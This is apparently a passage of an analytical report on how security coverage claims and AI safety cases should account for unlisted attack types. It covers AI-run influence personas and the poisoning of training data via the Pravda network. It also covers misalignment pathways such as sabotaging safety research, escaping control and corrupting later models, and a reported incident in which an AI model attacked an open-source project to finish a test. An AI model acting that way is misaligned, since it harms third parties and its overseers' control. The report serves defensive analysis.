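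The best case for a new category is false consensus, where the attacker deceives people about how many independent speakers hold a view. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each independent commenter would judge it correctly 60% of the time. One endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 1.5 to 1, and ten independent endorsements raise them to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. If one attacker controls all ten commenters, a reader who thinks they are independent becomes almost certain without good reason.

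People ran networks of fake supporters long before AI, a practice investigators call astroturfing, and the frameworks can already record it. AI could change how defenders detect these networks. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. For example, the French company's sites were exposed when they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Agents that wrote and behaved like different people would be much harder to find this way.

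False consensus created by adaptive personas should be its own technique under MITRE's test for new ATT&CK entries. It would still belong under an existing tactic because the aim has not changed.

### What a record of single accounts would miss

In Kenya, one operator used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, meant to look like the views of ordinary citizens. If 50 accounts each posted one, a moderator who reviewed them separately might find 50 acceptable opinions about electricity prices. Even if the moderator recognised every account as fake, a framework based on single accounts would record 50 fake profiles but not their common source, which made them deceptive as a group.

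Investigators already try to avoid this mistake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The kill chain also encourages investigators to connect accounts into one operation, but some of its rules reflect how people work.

Nimmo and Hutchins call disguising an asset "essentially static", because an operator chooses a persona and then maintains it. An agent that keeps changing its persona in response to other users doesn't fit that description well. They also count an operation as new if it changes most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. This rule makes sense when such changes take a lot of work. If AI makes them easy, investigators could record one continuing campaign as a dozen short ones and might conclude that each had failed.

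Coordination may also leave less evidence. Investigators have found human operators coordinating through chat groups and shared spreadsheets. Anthropic found operations in which shared instructions and memory files meant the people producing content "never needed to coordinate with or even know one another". An AI company may be able to see those files on its own service, but a social media company usually can't. If the operators run a model on their own computers, perhaps nobody outside the operation can see them. The kill chain includes only what investigators can observe or demonstrate, so it could record less coordination as coordination improved.

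### Campaigns aimed at machines

The mismatch is clearest when the intended audience is another AI system. Schroeder and colleagues discuss the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that duplicates articles across hundreds of web addresses. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for programs that collect text for training language models. Those models might later repeat the claims to people who have never visited the sites.

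An investigator using the kill chain could easily label this indiscriminate engagement, the tactic for operations that make no apparent effort to reach a particular audience. The label would be wrong if the network was deliberately targeting software. It would also make the operation look like a failure, because investigators would count human readers and find hardly any.

It is less clear whether this deserves a new category. Spammers have long written pages for search engines, and people could run the Pravda network without AI. The network's design is only indirect evidence of its purpose, and doesn't show that any model has absorbed its claims. But defenders would have to examine training data and chatbots' answers as well as social media posts, and a framework optimised for people targeting people gives them little reason to look there.

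## How coverage claims should allow for unknown categories

A security team that reports "90% coverage" could mean at least three things. It may have a defence against 90% of the entries in a catalogue, stop 90% of observed attacks, or stop 90% of possible attacks. The team can usually calculate only the first figure, but the managers who read it tend to care about the third. An attack from an unseen category lowers only the third figure until somebody records the attack.

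### What the 90% is a share of

The first two figures can differ widely. Suppose a catalogue has ten techniques, each attack uses only one, and 60% of attacks use the same one. A company that detects the other nine covers 90% of the catalogue but only 40% of attacks.

The share of catalogue entries covered is a popular measure because anyone can count the entries. But it gives common and rare techniques equal weight, and it includes preparations, such as renting servers, that attackers make before they touch the victim's network.

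The share of attacks a company detects is more useful than the share of techniques it detects. It can also be much higher, because a company can notice an attack without noticing every step. MITRE lists 26 techniques for GTG-1002's espionage campaign. If a company had an independent 10% chance of detecting each one, its chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.9^26, or about 94%.

In practice the chances aren't independent. An intruder who stays off the monitored machines, as the agents in the CrowdStrike case tried to do, avoids many detections at once. The calculation also ignores whether anyone responds in time. To measure this kind of coverage properly, a company needs records of whole attacks, including the order of the steps. Attack Flow, a tool from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lets analysts record an incident as a connected sequence.

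Nobody can count all the possible attacks, so any estimate of the share that a taxonomy covers depends on a judgement about which attacks could happen and how likely each one is. That judgement affects the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

### Weak detection of known techniques

High coverage can be misleading even when every attack is in the catalogue. Many companies colour the ATT&CK table green for the techniques they can detect and red for the rest. Feffer (2026) explains in *Beyond the Heatmap* that a green square often means only that somebody has written a detection rule and labelled it with that technique.

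Feffer, who leads work on detection at the Center, proposes counting implementations instead. An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique, described without the incidental details of one attacker's procedure. For example, an intruder can schedule a program to run later in several ways, which leave different traces. If eight ways are known and a company's rules detect two of them, its implementation coverage is 2 out of 8.

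A company with rules for 204 of ATT&CK's 227 main techniques would report 90% coverage. But if every technique had eight implementations and each rule caught two, the company would detect 408 of 1,816 implementations, or 22%.

Feffer also wants companies to measure the quality of each detection by its robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard the detection is to evade. A rule that looks for a particular file name fails if the attacker renames the file. Precision is how well the detection separates attacks from ordinary work. A rule that raises an alarm whenever anyone schedules a program is hard to evade, but it would raise false alarms all day in a normal office.

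The Center has tried these measures in two case studies. In the first, it examined 144 detection rules that use Windows security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone are not enough to judge the depth or quality of detection. In the second, it used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American critical infrastructure. It found that technique coverage can be high even when implementation coverage has gaps and the detections lack robustness and precision. Volt Typhoon is a demanding test because it relied heavily on tools that come with Windows, so much of its activity looked like an administrator's.

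The new measure is an improvement, but it also depends on a list. The Center compiled its implementations from ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that defenders run on their own systems. A company could detect all eight listed ways of scheduling a program and still miss a ninth. AI agents that write code during an attack, like those in the Italian campaign, could make such unlisted methods more likely.

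### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists use statistical methods to estimate how many species a survey missed. The same methods can estimate how many attack techniques a sample missed, if certain assumptions hold. All the figures in the examples below are invented.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the first method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose defenders have 1,000 observations of attackers' behaviour, and 40 types of behaviour appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be a new type is

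chance of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ observations = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

The reason is that 40 of the 1,000 observations are the only ones of their type. Each of those 40 would have looked new to someone who had seen the other 999. The next observation is in much the same position as any one of the 1,000 compared with the rest.

The second method, Chao1, estimates how many types are missing. It is named after the statistician Anne Chao and compares the types seen once with the types seen twice. If many types have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the survey is still turning up rare types and has probably missed a lot of others. With 40 types seen once and 16 seen twice, the estimate is

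missing types ≥ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 40² ÷ (2 × 16) = 50

The formula assumes that each type's count follows a Poisson distribution with its own average, λ. The chances of seeing a type zero, one and two times are then e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Adding up each chance over all types gives the expected number of types seen that many times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the expected number seen once can't exceed twice the product of the other two. Rearranging this and replacing the expected numbers seen once and twice with the observed numbers gives the formula.

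Chao1 estimates a minimum, because there could be any number of types so rare that the sample contains almost no trace of them. The two results are also consistent. If 50 missing types share a 4% chance, each has an average chance of 0.08%, or about one observation in 1,250, so it is not surprising that 1,000 observations missed them.

A third method, the rule of three, applies when a defence has never failed in testing. If a defence stops all of 300 independent test attacks, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of stopping all 300 attacks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely.

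Whether a defense that fails 1% of the time is safe enough depends on the number of attempts. An attacker who tries once will probably fail, but a set of agents making 10,000 independent attempts would succeed about 100 times.

### When the attackers change

All these methods assume that future attacks will come from the same population as the recorded ones. This assumption is fair for beetles in a forest from one month to the next, but poor if AI systems are starting to carry out attacks that people used to, because their costs and choices may differ from those of human attackers.

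Suppose the 1,000 observations all came from human attackers, and AI attackers will carry out 10% of future acts. If half of what the AI attackers do is new, the chance that the next act is new becomes

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 3.6% + 5% = 8.6%

The chance has more than doubled, and AI attackers account for over half of it although they carry out only a tenth of the acts. Another 10,000 observations of human attackers would not reveal this and would only make the defenders more confident in the 4% estimate.

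The 50% is invented, and the true figure could be low. Verizon found that fewer than 2.5% of the techniques in Anthropic's data were rare. If only 1% of AI attackers' acts were new, the overall chance would be 3.7%, slightly below the original estimate. Defenders cannot determine from the old data which of these figures to use, so they need observations of AI attackers, analysed separately.

Even then, results from one kind of AI attacker may be a poor guide to how another will perform. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network on every run it completed, but someone who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol could have applied the rule of three and concluded that AI attackers rarely break in.

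Observations also have to be reasonably independent. Anthropic's study has 13,873 observations, but they come from 832 accounts, and one person tends to make similar choices. The study therefore contains less information about what a new attacker would do than 13,873 independent observations would.

Closed label sets cause a different error. They force every observation into an existing category, which can make an incomplete catalogue look nearly complete. In the example, suppose 30 of the 40 types seen once had no entry in the catalogue, and analysts labelled each as some common technique. Only 10 types would still appear once, so the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 4% to 1%, and Chao1 would fall from 50 missing types to about 3.

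Defenders can check for some of these problems by making an estimate from one year's data and comparing it with the next year's data. If they predicted that 4% of observations would be new and 9% were, the population has probably changed or the labelling was poor. But they would learn this a year late, and only about attacks that somebody detected.

### Safety cases and the missing route

AI developers increasingly present their coverage claims in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades.

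*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on an inability argument, which claims that a model can't cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer breaks this claim down into a set of dangerous capabilities and presents evidence that the model has none of them. The paper offers this sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that such an argument would be sound.

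Goemans and colleagues (2024) gave an early and more detailed example for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with risk models, which describe how someone could use the AI to cause harm. They use each risk model to derive proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack. They then specify how to run the tests and connect the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. This makes each step of the reasoning visible, so a critic can say which one is wrong.

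The weakest step is often the claim that the list of risk models is complete. Suppose a developer identifies five routes to a serious cyberattack, and after testing there is a 1% chance that the model can follow each of them and a 20% chance that the list omits a route the model can follow. If these chances are independent, the chance that the model can follow at least one route is 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.8, or about 24%. Further tests might cut the chance for each listed route to 0.1%, but the total would still be about 20%. The developer would do better to spend the extra effort looking for a sixth route.

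Developers can record this kind of doubt with Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2020. In this method, a "defeater" is a reason an argument might fail. "We may have missed a risk model" is a defeater for almost any inability argument. The people writing the case put each defeater next to the claim it threatens, and they have to show that it is wrong, change the case, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

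Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a cyber safety case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, although trying to do so could improve the case. This difficulty is a good reason to treat the 20% in the example as a rough judgement. Writing it down still helps, because a reviewer who thinks it should be 5% or 50% can explain why.

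### The European duty to look further

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must look for risks beyond those it lists. They can sign the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four listed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

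Signatories also commit to listing a wider range of risks that their model could create and identifying which could cause large-scale harm. They must consider serious incidents and near misses, including information about similar models. Their tests must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a developer that runs only a fixed set of cyber tests would not meet the commitment.

A duty to look for new risks is better than a fixed list, because the July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project, would count as relevant information even though nobody was harmed. But the duty doesn't determine how hard a developer looks, so one company might hire twenty outsiders for a month while another holds a meeting. Regulators could compare these searches more easily if each company recorded who searched, for how long, and which proposed risks it rejected.

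### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer handles completeness. One part covers the risk that a misaligned model uses its access to an organisation's systems in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. It lists eight pathways, including doing deliberately poor safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, escaping the company's control, and interfering with government decisions.

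Anthropic treats harm through these eight pathways separately from harm through any other. This is good practice because the argument then includes the unlisted risks. In a section headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that these unlisted risks are low, essentially because its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and these are the pathways they could find.

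That is some evidence, because capable people who search hard usually find the obvious routes, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the rest of the report. Anthropic gives this claim about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. None of the four headings under "Limitations" is about a missing pathway.

The Mythos 5 incident is a useful check on the list of eight pathways, especially because Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. Attacking a stranger's software to finish a test doesn't fit neatly into any of the pathways. The incident doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because the pathways are meant to cover catastrophes and the attack failed. But a successful attack on widely used software could do enormous damage, so the incident is a reason to consider adding a ninth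 pathway.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

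They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A monitor designed for eight pathways may miss a ninth, but a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe cannot cause one by any pathway. The argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. It also covers unlisted pathways only if the developer has measured general skills, such as long-term planning, as well as performance on tasks drawn from the list.

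METR's review was itself "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this. Reviewers of any coverage claim should likewise judge separately whether it is probably true and whether the evidence supports it. If they judge only whether it is probably true, readers can't tell whether the claim came from careful testing or a lucky guess.

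### Whether unknown threats can justify anything

A sceptic could object that "unknown unknowns" can justify any conclusion. A vendor can cite them to sell any product, a regulator to ban any model, and a pessimist to dismiss any test. No result could prove any of the three wrong, because there might always be something nobody has thought of.

The objection is right about arguments that rest only on the possibility of an unknown attack. That possibility applies to a new AI agent, the software it replaces and paper files, so by itself it is no reason to prefer one to another. A useful argument also needs a reason why more unknown attacks are possible in one case. For example, an agent with open internet access and an administrator's password can do more things that nobody has listed than an agent with neither.

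An organisation deciding whether to guard against unlisted attacks also has to estimate what the precaution would cost. Suppose a hospital would lose £5 million if an attack destroyed its patient records. Offline backups would cost £40,000 a year and prevent 80% of that loss, or £4 million. They are worth buying if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 1%, since 1% of £4 million is £40,000. The hospital doesn't need to know the exact chance of an unlisted attack. It only needs to judge whether the combined chance of unlisted attacks and known ones, such as ransomware, is above 1%.

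If a vendor charged £1 million for a system that gives the same protection, the chance of an unknown attack would have to be above 25% a year to justify the price. Knowing that there may be attacks we haven't thought of falls far short of supporting that estimate. So a hospital that takes unknown attacks seriously can still refuse to pay for most protections against them.

Finally, the size of the allowance should change with the evidence. It should shrink if analysts who are free to answer "none of these" hardly ever do, or if open-ended tests of new models stop producing surprises, and grow if next year's incidents include several that fit no entry.

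A company that leaves unknown attacks out of its calculation in effect sets their probability to zero, which is a more extreme guess than 1% or 5%. ATT&CK had no tactic for destructive attacks until 2019, so a guess of zero would have been wrong before then.

### A claim that can expire

A company could put all this into a single paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, we tested our office network with 300 simulated attacks and stopped 270 (90%) before they reached their goal. We stopped 190 of 200 attacks by hired testers and 80 of 100 by AI agents. Two analysts separately compared every action with version 20 of ATT&CK. In 20 attacks (7%), both found at least one action that fitted no entry, and we stopped 11 of those 20. We did not test attacks on our suppliers or attacks by our own AI agents. This claim expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if we change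 the network substantially or a clearly more capable AI model becomes available to attackers.

The overall figure is still 90%, but readers can now see that it depends on the mix of attackers. The company stopped 95% of the attacks by people and 80% of those by AI agents. If AI agents carried out half of all attacks, the company could expect to stop 87.5% of the total. Readers who expect AI agents to account for a larger share can redo the calculation.

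Without the version number, nobody could tell whether a later fall in the unmapped share came from MITRE's editing or from a change in what attackers do.

The 11 out of 20 may be the most useful figure in the paragraph because it is the only one that indicates how the company copes with behaviour outside the catalogue. At 55%, it is far worse than the headline figure. Twenty attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and the testers' attacks may not have been as surprising as a real attacker's. Even so, a company that knows it stopped only about half of them has a reason to limit what an intruder could do after getting in.

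The unmapped share covers only what these testers and agents happened to do, so a share of zero would not mean that ATT&CK was complete. The company should also let its agents choose their own methods, within a network they can't leave. If it gave them a script based on ATT&CK, it would find very little outside ATT&CK.

The expiry date in the example falls around the time of MITRE's next expected release. Six months may be too long when models are improving quickly, so the claim can expire sooner if a more capable model comes out. Repeating all 300 tests is expensive, so the company could first have the new model try the 30 attacks that succeeded and a sample of the 270 that failed. If the new model succeeds at many attacks that the old one failed, the company should withdraw the 90% figure until it has rerun the full test.
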